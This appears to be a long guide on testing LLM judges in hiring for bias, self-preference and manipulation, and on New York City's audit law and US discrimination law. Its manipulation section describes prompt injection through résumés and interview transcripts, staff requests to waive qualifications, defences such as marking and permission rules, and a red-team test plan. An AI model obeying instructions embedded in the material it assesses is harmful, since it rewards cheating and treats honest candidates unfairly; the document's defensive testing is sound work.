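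The paper presents this as a form of gender bias because women hedge more. But the difference it cites is small. In job interviews, women use 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men use 20.3. That is about 5.5 hedges against 5.1 in a 250-word answer, whereas the test compared heavily hedged answers with answers that had none. The effect on women as a group is probably slight, but it could be serious for anyone who hedges a lot, and for groups whose manners or second language make them sound less certain. The models were also fairly small, so an employer can't tell from this result whether a leading model has the same fault.

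Dialect can have a similar effect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024, cited by Bommasani and colleagues) found that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A name-swap test would have missed this bias because it didn't depend on names. Second-language writing poses the same kind of risk in education. Both the trained engine and the LLMs that Huang and Wilson compared gave students still learning English scores that differed from human scores.

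An accent can lower a person's score by causing errors in the transcript that the AI judge reads, like the error that took two points off Ines's score. An employer can test for this by having people with different accents read the same answers aloud, then comparing the transcription errors and final scores. The recordings should be made over ordinary phone lines and include the accents of the employer's actual applicants.

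There is less evidence on disability. Wilson and Caliskan cite an experiment by Glazko and colleagues (2024) in which ChatGPT ranked résumés. Those that mentioned a disability-related award came first in only 25% of cases, although an award should help a candidate.

Comparing selection rates rarely works for disability. Many applicants don't disclose a disability, and those who do may face different obstacles, as a deaf applicant and one with dyslexia would. Guler and Zhu's 2026 review of disability in AI-mediated hiring, which Zhao and Wei list, also identifies tensions over disclosure. Testers have to examine the obstacles directly. The examiner at New York University that interrupted students when they paused to think would presumably also interrupt someone who stammers, and no rubric could score the part of the answer they didn't get to give. People with relevant disabilities should therefore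 try the whole interview before it goes into use, while someone checks both what the system recorded and how it scored them.

### Gaps that averages hide

An impact ratio can also look fine when it combines jobs in which different groups do badly. Suppose a vendor's tool passes 60% of men and 40% of women for one job, and the reverse for another job with the same number and mix of applicants. Both groups have an overall pass rate of 50%, which gives a combined impact ratio of 1, but the ratio for each job is 0.67.

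Bommasani and colleagues found this kind of masking in data from pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. A name-swap test would have been pointless because the models scored gameplay, not names. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, so every group passed the four-fifths rule.

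The researchers then calculated the ratio separately for each position where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 136 of 772 positions (17.6%). Testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, and correcting for this reduced the share to 10.6%. The positions that still showed adverse impact received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and for White applicants, 0.5% did.

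Pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from each model while building it, so a vendor's testing before release doesn't guarantee equal results among later applicants. The data show unequal outcomes but include no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so someone would still have to find out whether the games measured anything that justified those outcomes.

Salary and working hours can also hide differences. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited five years of records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, with about 497,000 entries that each match one candidate with one vacancy. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and draw up shortlists for employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, but the shortlists were less even.

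| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for other jobs. Age also mattered, with a ratio of 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates can't reveal this gap, because people missing from the data have no selection rate. The gap may be a fault in the records, in which case the agency can't tell how its older clients fare.

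As Galdón-Clavell argues, an audit of overall hiring would have found this system fair. But outcomes were nearly equal in hiring, while the gaps were in shortlisting, so the contrast comes partly from looking at a different stage and not only from looking at smaller groups. The same person can also appear in many records, so the results are less certain than half a million records would suggest.

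The audit can't show that the software caused the gaps either. Staff chose the search terms without recording them, the platform let them filter by sex and age, and the vendor didn't disclose its ranking method. The data also lacked qualifications and experience, and 24% of records lacked gender. Being unfairly left off a shortlist harms an applicant whether the software or its user is at fault, but the agency needs to know which one is before it can fix the problem.

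The results also changed enough between 2017 and 2022 that an audit in either year would have given a poor picture of the other. The shortlisting gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to under 1.3. Part of that is arithmetic, since the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9% and low rates leave less room for a gap. But the impact ratio also seems to have improved, from roughly 0.7 to nearly 0.9.

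### Testing one's own system

An employer or school can begin the name-swap test with the 200 cases from its validation plan. It should use several names for each group, of similar frequency and social background, and change pronouns and other clues to match. The test must use the same prompt, model and cut-off as the real assessments. As in the rewording test, it needs to score each original twice to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Random score changes should go in both directions about equally often, so an excess in one direction is evidence of bias.

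Two hundred pairs are too few to detect a gap of two percentage points in pass rates, but enough to detect a difference of just under one point out of 100 in average scores, if repeated runs vary by 4 points as in the earlier example. So the employer should compare scores even if recruiters will only see a pass or a fail. If there is a gap, hiding names from the AI judge is a sensible first fix, but Gaebler and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may not change who gets selected.

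The experts' blind scores allow a third comparison, which comes closest to what most people mean by bias. Among the candidates the experts would pass, the employer can count how many from each group the AI rejects. This takes qualifications into account, which selection rates don't, and it uses real answers, including any accents and hesitations. Small samples are again a weakness. If the sample includes 50 qualified men and 50 qualified women, and the AI wrongly rejects 5 of the men and 10 of the women, the difference could easily be chance, though it is still a good reason to score more cases before launch. The comparison will also miss any prejudice that the experts share with the AI.

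Once the system is running, the employer should calculate selection rates separately for each job and each stage, including the stage where people abandon the interview. A small employer can combine several rounds of hiring for the same job, provided the model and rubric haven't changed. The employer should choose the subgroups in advance, because testing 20 subgroups at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system is fair.

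When a real gap appears, the scores on individual criteria are the best place to look for its cause. If most of the gap comes from the point for unbroken employment, the employer can check whether that criterion predicts how well someone runs a shift, and drop it if it doesn't. The AI shortlists in Avery and colleagues' experiment were more diverse than the recruiters', but an employer would need the same evidence about the criteria to know whether they were also fairer.

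## Testing for manipulation by candidates

In the tests described so far, the testers changed the résumés and answers. Candidates change them too, because they know or guess that an AI will read them. Some of these changes are cheating and some are ordinary job-hunting, so an employer or school has to decide what counts as cheating before it starts looking for it.

### What counts as cheating

| What the candidate does | Acceptable if | Cheating if |
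|---|---|---|
| Embeds instructions to the AI judge | Never | Always |
| Has an AI write the material | The facts are true and the assessment doesn't measure writing | The AI invents facts, or the assessment measures writing |
| Gets real-time help during an interview | The organisation allows it, or the candidate needs it because of a disability | The answers have to be the candidate's own |
| Presents herself differently for an AI | She emphasises real strengths | She lies |

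Only embedded instructions are wrong in every case, because they contain no information about the candidate. They are like a forged note from the head of personnel slipped into an interviewer's papers. Candidates used the other tactics long before AI, when they asked friends to improve their résumés or tried to guess what an interviewer wanted to hear.

Whether AI writing is cheating depends on what the score is for. An AI-written essay defeats the purpose of an essay exam, which is one reason universities are turning to oral exams. Ines has applied to run a shift, so it hardly matters who polished her résumé as long as she did the things it lists.

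Real-time help is harder to judge. A candidate who reads out an AI's answers from a second screen is cheating if the interview is supposed to show what she knows. But live captions for a deaf candidate are not cheating, and a software firm may want to see how people work with an AI. The employer should therefore say in the invitation which help it allows.

### Why an LLM judge may follow a candidate's instructions

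The software that assembled the prompt for Ines's interview joined the employer's instructions, the rubric and her transcript into one text. The model has to infer from the text alone which parts are instructions and which are evidence, and it sometimes gets this wrong. As a result, it may follow a sentence in a résumé that is phrased as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

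Staff can exploit the same weakness. A recruiter who wants to help a friend might ask the model to ignore a missing qualification, and it may comply even though only a manager is allowed to make exceptions.

Roy and colleagues tested both problems in their second study, with the same four open-weight models as in their first. For the staff requests they used 56 résumés, four for each of the 14 jobs, and half of the résumés lacked three required qualifications. A user without authority asked the model to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65% of the time. Compliance fell to 6% when the prompt also stated what users were allowed to change, and to about 1% when the user's text was marked as well.

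Permission rules and marking are two separate defences. With permission rules, the application checks who has logged in and gives the model that person's role and a list of what each role may do. A user can't gain an administrator's role by claiming to be an administrator, because the role comes from the login. With marking, software puts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, so that every part of it shows where it came from.

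Roy and colleagues also tested requests from authorised users, because a model that refused every request would look perfectly secure but block legitimate exceptions. With both defences in place, three of the four models carried out every authorised request.

### Instructions inside résumés

Roy and colleagues tried several types of instruction in three positions in résumés. They compared an unprotected prompt with four protected ones, all of which warned the model that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions. Three of the four also enclosed, marked or encoded the résumé text.

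How well these defences work depends on the model. The warning alone stopped every attempt against GPT-OSS. Combining it with marking greatly reduced compliance with the embedded instructions in MiniMax and DeepSeek, but Nemotron kept following them. The drop in compliance from about 96% to below 6% reported in the paper's introduction therefore can't apply to every model. An employer that copies another firm's defence, or keeps its own but changes the model, can't assume that the defence will work.

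The study also used artificial résumés and attacks fixed in advance, whereas a real candidate could read about the defences and try something new. It did not test whether marking the text changes how a model scores honest résumés, so an employer should switch the defences on before running its validation plan.

A more basic limit is that the defences only tell the model where the boundary is, without making it impossible to cross. For staff requests, a safer design gives users no way to send free text to the AI judge. A manager who wants to waive a requirement can record the waiver in ordinary software, under her own name, without involving the model. This doesn't work for résumés and interview answers, because the model has to read them.

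### How often candidates hide text

Most evidence on prompt injection comes from laboratories, but in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés for text that software can extract but people can't see. The résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment software company that employs one of the paper's authors and uses the study's detectors in its products.

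About 1% of the résumés contained hidden text that seemed intended to influence screening. In over 90% of these, the hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or other job-related text, presumably to match more searches, and included no instructions. By the paper's figures, hidden instructions appeared in roughly one résumé in 900 in one dataset and one in 2,600 in the other. Among the 212 candidates for Ines's job, an employer can therefore expect about two résumés with hidden text and probably none with a hidden instruction.

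Applicants hid keywords in résumés before LLMs were used to judge them. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés from 2019 to 2023 contained hidden text. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious, though some may have become better at hiding text. They also call their 1% figure a lower bound, but about 14% of the flags from the detector they used were wrong, so the true share could also be lower. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither of their detectors had flagged, but a sample that small could easily miss a rate of 2% or 3%.

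Manipulation can do harm even when it is rare. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text with no new qualifications to résumés. The text reliably improved a candidate's rank when candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. When candidates differed in quality, the text helped less on average but sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. If hidden text works the same way, an attempt is most likely to succeed while such attempts are rare, as they still seem to be.

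An employer can remove most hidden text without accusing anyone by having the software turn each page into an image and read the text from that. The AI judge then receives roughly what a person would see, including any visible boasting.

### Judges that prefer AI-written text

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It can distort a ranking even if every candidate is honest. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested it with 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had an LLM write a new one from the rest, within a set range of lengths. The model then saw only the two summaries of each person, in random order, and chose the stronger.

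An LLM may write better summaries than most people, so Xu and colleagues controlled for quality. They adjusted statistically for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people compare pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

The measure of bias is the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. After the statistical adjustment, the gap was 67 to 82 points for the larger models, 28 for Mistral 7B, and 12 for a very small Llama model. GPT-4o had a gap of 82 points, so it would choose its own summary over an equally good human one about 91% of the time. The three models that Xu and colleagues checked against human judgments also tended to pick their own summaries when people had preferred the human one.

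"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. DeepSeek did favour its own text over that of two rivals, but only by 12 to 16 points after adjustment, and the comparisons based on human judgments showed no clear self-preference between models. A general preference for LLM prose would explain these results about as well as self-preference would. The experiment can't separate the two because no model had to choose between a human summary and one by a different LLM.

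The new summaries may also have been more informative, since the LLM was given the whole résumé and some of the human summaries were only a few words long. Xu and colleagues partly answered this objection by having the LLMs polish the human summaries instead of writing new ones. The bias was generally smaller but didn't go away.

The researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on hiring. Each pool had ten résumés from five candidates, with two versions per candidate that had different summaries, and the model chose four finalists. An unbiased model would choose two résumés with each kind of summary on average. Résumés with summaries the model had written were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was among the largest in sales and accounting and among the smallest in agriculture.

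People who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage. Suppose two applicants have the same record, but one wrote her summary with the chatbot that came with her phone and the other wrote his himself. The employer chose its AI judge on price. None of them did anything wrong, but he is less likely to get an interview, and no one will find out why. If he was the better candidate, the employer loses too. As more applicants use LLMs, the advantage of doing so should shrink, but the few who don't will still be at a disadvantage, and they may well include people with little access to the tools or little confidence in using them.

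### Remedies for self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text and to consider only its quality. In the second, they had two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the judge.

| Gap in favour of the judge's own text (points) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
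| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but it may work partly by adding noise. Two voters choosing at random would outvote the judge a quarter of the time. That would halve any gap, reducing GPT-4o's from 82 points to 41, without any model judging more fairly. Random voters would overrule the judge just as often when it had correctly picked the stronger candidate. Small models can be poor judges of qualifications, as Castleman and colleagues found with a small Llama model, so an employer that uses a vote should repeat the missing-qualification test on the whole panel.

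It may be better to give the AI judge less prose, for example by leaving out the summary and having it check each required qualification against the work history. These results all come from models of GPT-4o's generation, which are more than a year old, so employers have to measure how large the bias is in a current model.

### Changing one's behaviour for an AI

Candidates also behave differently when they expect an AI to assess them. In 12 studies with 13,342 people, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (*AI assessment changes human behavior*, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI because they believe that an AI values this.

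One of the studies also asked some people to describe themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people described themselves as more analytical for human assessors too, but the increase was more than twice as large for an AI.

These shifts are modest, but they can matter near a cut-off. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of the participants would qualify only when they expected an AI to assess them. This figure probably overstates the effect, because people rarely give identical answers on two occasions, so some would have crossed the cut-off even with the same assessor both times.

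The effect also appeared when something was at stake. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, knowing that the ranking would decide whether they could join a paid research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to assess them ranked analytical attributes higher. On a freelancing site, 278 applicants for a real event-planning job showed a similar difference, though the researchers couldn't assign them to groups fully at random.

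Changing people's beliefs about the AI removed the effect. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to write down why an algorithm might also be able to focus on emotion and intuition, those people presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people who expected a human. Telling candidates that a human would make the final decision only reduced the effect.

Besides emphasising their analytical side, which isn't lying, candidates may exaggerate more for an AI. The University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* describes a study of hundreds of online job seekers who recorded video interviews. They reported more deceptive embellishment when they expected an AI to evaluate them. The AI scored those who exaggerated as highly as those who described the same qualifications honestly, while human evaluators generally marked the exaggerators down. Candidates who were told what the AI would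 look for behaved as authentically as those who expected a human evaluator.

By contrast, an earlier study by Langer, König and Hemsing, *Is anybody listening?* (2020), found signs that automatic evaluation reduces deceptive impression management (dishonest attempts to look good). Candidates' ideas about AI may have changed since then, and people may exaggerate more when they think an AI can't catch them. An employer therefore can't predict whether AI evaluation will make its own candidates more or less deceptive.

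The easiest precaution is to tell candidates what the AI scores. In *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) also recommend checking regularly whether candidates are becoming more alike. Candidates try to game the criteria even when they have to guess them, and they may guess wrong, so keeping the criteria secret doesn't prevent the gaming that employers often worry about. If Ines knows that problem-solving includes showing that the problem didn't come back, she will mention that there were no more wrong loads without waiting for a follow-up question. That makes her score more accurate, because she did fix the problem.

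### A routine for launch and model changes

*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) describes an AI interview system with built-in tests of whether its LLM judge responds to evidence and ignores talk that adds none. After each answer, the judge estimated how likely the candidate was to be at a low, medium or high level on each criterion. For the second test, the researchers inserted an exchange in which the candidate boasted, repeated herself or talked about something irrelevant. The judge passed if none of its estimates moved by more than four percentage points.

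In one comparison, two judges used the same model. The judge that assessed everything afresh after each answer passed 0% to 2% of these tests, while the one that updated its previous estimates passed 87% to 100%. The first judge's failures don't necessarily mean that boasting raised its estimates, since they may vary by more than four points whenever it repeats an assessment.

A judge that never changed its estimates would also pass, so Stuart and colleagues tested how judges respond to real evidence too. The updating judge responded correctly to new evidence in 88% to 97% of cases. But when a later answer showed that a candidate had played a smaller part in some medium-level work than she had first implied, the judge lowered its estimate only half the time. A candidate who exaggerates early and is honest later might therefore keep some of the undeserved credit.

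An employer or school can run the following tests on cases from its validation plan.

| Test | Material | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded instructions | 100 cases well below the cut-off, each with an instruction added | None passes |
| Staff requests | The same request from users with and without authority | Only authorised requests take effect |
| Empty additions | 100 cases with boasting, repetition or irrelevant talk added | Scores change no more than between ordinary runs |
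| AI rewriting | The same 100 cases, rewritten by the judge's own model and by a rival, with no change in the facts | Average scores stay level |
| False alarms | 100 clean résumés made with common templates and software | The detector flags none |
| Real-time help | Volunteers who answer some questions alone and some with an AI's help | The detector flags only the answers given with help |

Somebody with security experience should write the embedded instructions, vary their type and position, and keep them confidential. The test should cover interviews as well as résumés, because a spoken instruction ends up in the transcript. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success.

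For the rewriting test, a person should first check that the AI hasn't added or dropped any facts. If both rewritten versions score higher than the originals, the judge favours AI prose in general. If only the judge's own version scores higher, the judge is showing self-preference in the strict sense.

The first four tests need no volunteers, so the organisation can store the cases and repeat them whenever the model, prompt or rubric changes. It should write new embedded instructions each time, since candidates will try new ones too. It should repeat the false-alarm test whenever the detector changes, and it needs the volunteers again only when the interview format or the detector changes.

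None of these tests shows how real candidates respond to being told about the AI. To find out, the employer can explain the criteria to a random half of its applicants, then check whether their AI scores agree better with blind human scores than the other half's do.

### When a flag may be wrong

Zhang and colleagues used two detectors. The first looks for text that is practically invisible on the page and has an LLM judge whether it is an attempt at manipulation. The second compares an image of the page with the text that software extracts from it. Human reviewers confirmed all 100 résumés they sampled from those flagged by both detectors, but only 60% of those flagged by the first alone and 48% of those flagged by the second alone.

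The false alarms came from decorative text, leftover watermarks and unusual headers and footers. The image-based detector also reported visible text as hidden. At least one detector flagged 878 of the 62,029 résumés that both processed. An employer that automatically rejected all 878 would have wrongly rejected about 154 people.

General-purpose detectors did far worse on a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One caught 87 of the 100 but flagged well over 9,000 résumés in total. Two others caught only seven and five, mainly because they look for explicit instructions, which most hidden text doesn't contain.

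Even a confirmed flag doesn't prove that the candidate knew. Suppose Ines used a free résumé template and its designer had left a list of warehouse skills in the footer, in text that no one can see. The detector would be right about the page and wrong about her. A fair procedure would treat her like this:

1. Remove the flagged text and score the rest as usual. If the result is the same, the flag needn't delay her application.
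2. Have a person look at the exact passage on the page and in the extracted text. A second detector can help, and running both costs less than two cents per résumé at the prices in Zhang and colleagues' study.
3. If it still looks deliberate, show her the passage and ask how it got there before deciding anything.
4. Let a person decide, under a rule that candidates could read before they applied. A hidden instruction is a good reason for rejection if she wrote it. Hidden keywords that match her real experience are a much weaker one.

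Flags for AI writing or real-time help deserve even less trust, because there is usually no hidden passage to inspect. Suppose 40 of 400 students had an AI write their essays, and a detector flags 32 of them along with 5% of the 360 honest students. Then 18 of the 50 flagged students did nothing wrong. A pause or a glance away from the camera is also weak evidence of outside help, since it may come from a stammer, a second language or a noisy room.

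The best check on these flags is a short conversation with the candidate about the work. Someone who wrote the essay can usually explain why a paragraph is there, and someone who ran the shift can describe what went wrong on it. The organisation should hold the same conversation with a few unflagged candidates, so that the examiner doesn't know who is under suspicion. It should also count flags by group, as it does rejections, because a detector that misclassifies careful second-language English as AI writing would be a new source of the bias the organisation has just tested for.

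## Meeting New York City's audit law and US discrimination law

New York City requires employers to have some hiring tools audited for bias every year and to notify candidates. US discrimination law applies to AI judges as it does to every other way of choosing people, and it lets rejected candidates sue over the results, so an employer can lose a discrimination case even with a valid audit.

### Which tools New York's law covers

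The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to any "automated employment decision tool". This means a process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation and that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgment in hiring or promotion. The law covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, and remote jobs attached to one. Employment agencies located in the city must comply wherever the job is. The law covers screening as well as final decisions, so having a person make the final decision doesn't exempt a tool.

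The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

| How the employer uses the AI | Does the law cover it? |
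|---|---|
| The AI interviews candidates and recruiters judge the transcripts | No, because the AI issues no score or recommendation |
| Everyone above a cut-off advances | Yes, because nothing else counts |
| The AI score counts for 40%, a skills test for 30% and a recruiter's rating for 30% | Yes, because the AI score has the most weight |
| Each of the three counts for a third | Apparently not |
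| A recruiter sees the score and then decides | It depends on how heavily she relies on it |
| The AI searches a database for people to invite | No, because they haven't applied for a job |

An employer can therefore avoid the law by cutting a score's weight from 40% to a third, without changing the tool. The official weight may also understate the score's influence. If recruiters give almost everyone a 3 or a 4, as they often did in Avery and colleagues' experiment, and the AI's scores vary more, those scores will determine most of the ranking even with equal weights.

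Suppose Ines's depot and its office are in Queens. The law should apply to her employer, because its recruiter worked down the list from the top until his time ran out, so the score alone decided whom he called. The employer could claim exemption because he was free to call anyone, but any employer making that claim should at least check how often its recruiters pick someone from further down the list. The speech software that transcribed "bay" as "day" is exempt in any case, because the rule excludes transcription.

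The rule covers AI only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their relative importance. An employer that wrote its own rubric might also argue that the rubric, not a computer, did this. The argument looks weak for an LLM judge, because the model works out how much each phrase of an answer should affect the score.

Nobody checks these decisions in advance. An employer that considers its tool exempt doesn't have to tell the city or publish its reasons. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs was exempt, a problem the study calls "null compliance."

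### Auditors, data and ratios

The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial stake in either. The city doesn't approve auditors. A vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers, but the department's guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), makes each employer responsible for ensuring an audit took place.

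An audit normally uses records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. An employer may rely on other employers' records if it is using the tool for the first time or adds its own records to theirs. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The city has set no standard for significance or for the test data, but the published summary must explain where the data came from. Auditors may not infer candidates' race or sex, so an employer that never asked for this information will need other employers' records or test data.

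For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median of all candidates. The median may be far from the employer's cut-off. For example, if a tool scores 200 candidates and the employer advances the top 40, the cut-off is well above the median.

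| | Men (100) | Women (100) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Above the employer's cut-off | 28 | 12 | 0.43 |

The scoring method would give a ratio of 1.00, and the published results would not show that men were more than twice as likely to advance. An employer should also ask the auditor to calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

The audit also has no pass mark. The department's rule illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The tool scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, so one more above the median would raise the ratio to 0.44. But even if the gap held up in a much larger sample, the audit law wouldn't require the employer to stop using the tool. The department's guide says that the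 law requires no specific action whatever the results, but warns that discrimination law still applies.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a clearly labelled link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of candidates in each group, their selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool. The audit is valid for one year, and the summary must stay posted for six months after the employer last uses the tool.

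### Notice and fines

The employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess, at least ten business days before using it. A notice on the careers page is enough, and it doesn't have to mention a particular job. If a candidate asks in writing, the employer must also explain within 30 days what kind of data the tool uses, where the data came from and how long the employer keeps it, unless the website already has this information.

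The notice has to explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, if one is available. Under the department's rule, employers don't have to provide an alternative, although the law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), describes the ability to request one as a right to "opt out". A candidate may have a right to an accommodation under disability law, but someone who simply distrusts the AI may have to accept it or withdraw.

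A first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe between $14,500 and $44,000. Each missing notice is also a separate violation. If all 212 applicants for Ines's job lived in the city and none received a notice, the maximum fine would be at least $106,000. The employer could have avoided this fine by posting a one-paragraph notice on its careers page in time.

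### What the audit leaves out

A tool that assigned scores at random would do very well in a large audit, because every group would have about the same chance of a high score. The audit doesn't measure validity, so it can't distinguish this tool from one that identifies good shift supervisors. It also doesn't measure consistency, so it wouldn't show whether Ines could get a 13 on one run and a 15 on the next.

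The audit also doesn't test for manipulation. A judge that obeyed instructions hidden in résumés could have perfect impact ratios if candidates in every group hid them equally often. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability, so it could show no disparities for a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 50 or marks down people who stammer.

The law also requires an audit every year but not after every change to the system. A vendor could replace the model the week after an audit. This would probably shift the scores, as it did in Sunkavalli's tests, but the vendor's customers could keep the old audit results on their websites for the rest of the year.

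Finally, the department's guide explicitly allows an employer to rely on audit data pooled from companies that hired for different positions, provided it meets the other conditions. This kind of averaging hid the gaps in the pymetrics data.

### Weak enforcement until 2026

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner of the department that enforces the city's audit law told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the work, and had received few complaints.

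The New York State Comptroller examined the department's record from July 2023 to June 2025 in Report 2024-N-6, published in December 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The number may be so low because complaints got lost. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

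The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the posting of results. Nobody had fully investigated these potential violations, and one company may account for several of them. All 32 companies were already known to have published an audit, so the review can't show how many of the employers that had published nothing should have done so.

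The department disputed that violations were widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that the department refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations. Since candidates rarely know that an AI scored them, enforcement that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

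The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November. The department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among Levine's early priorities. Hoodline reported that in May 2026 a council member proposed a separate office to receive complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The city's AI strategy also stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

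It isn't yet clear how much of this new capacity will go to hiring tools, since Levine's other priorities include subscriptions, hidden fees and personalised prices. Employers would still be unwise to expect lax enforcement to continue, because the Comptroller's audit lists faults that investigators can look for, and the audits that employers publish are easy to find.

### How disparate impact works

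US law recognises two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is deliberate, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice excludes one group more than others without a good reason. Disparate impact matters more for AI because a rejected candidate doesn't have to prove intent. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, sex and other characteristics, allows both kinds of claim.

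A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps. The candidate first has to show that a particular practice causes a significant difference in outcomes between groups. The employer then has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the candidate can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally useful practice that does less harm.

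Under the rubric that gives a point for five years of unbroken employment, a woman who missed the cut-off by one point would first have to show that the criterion excludes more women than men. The employer would then need evidence that people with unbroken careers run shifts better. Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the central question is whether a screening method measures what the job requires. Much of the evidence from a validation plan is therefore also what an employer would need in court, whereas a New York bias audit helps only with the first step of showing unequal exclusion.

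An employer that finds a gap can't give women a lower cut-off. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The employer can drop the criterion for everyone or replace it with one that predicts performance better.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, says that companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and a disability. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies. This was unusual because discrimination law mainly applies to employers, and Workday wasn't hiring for those jobs.

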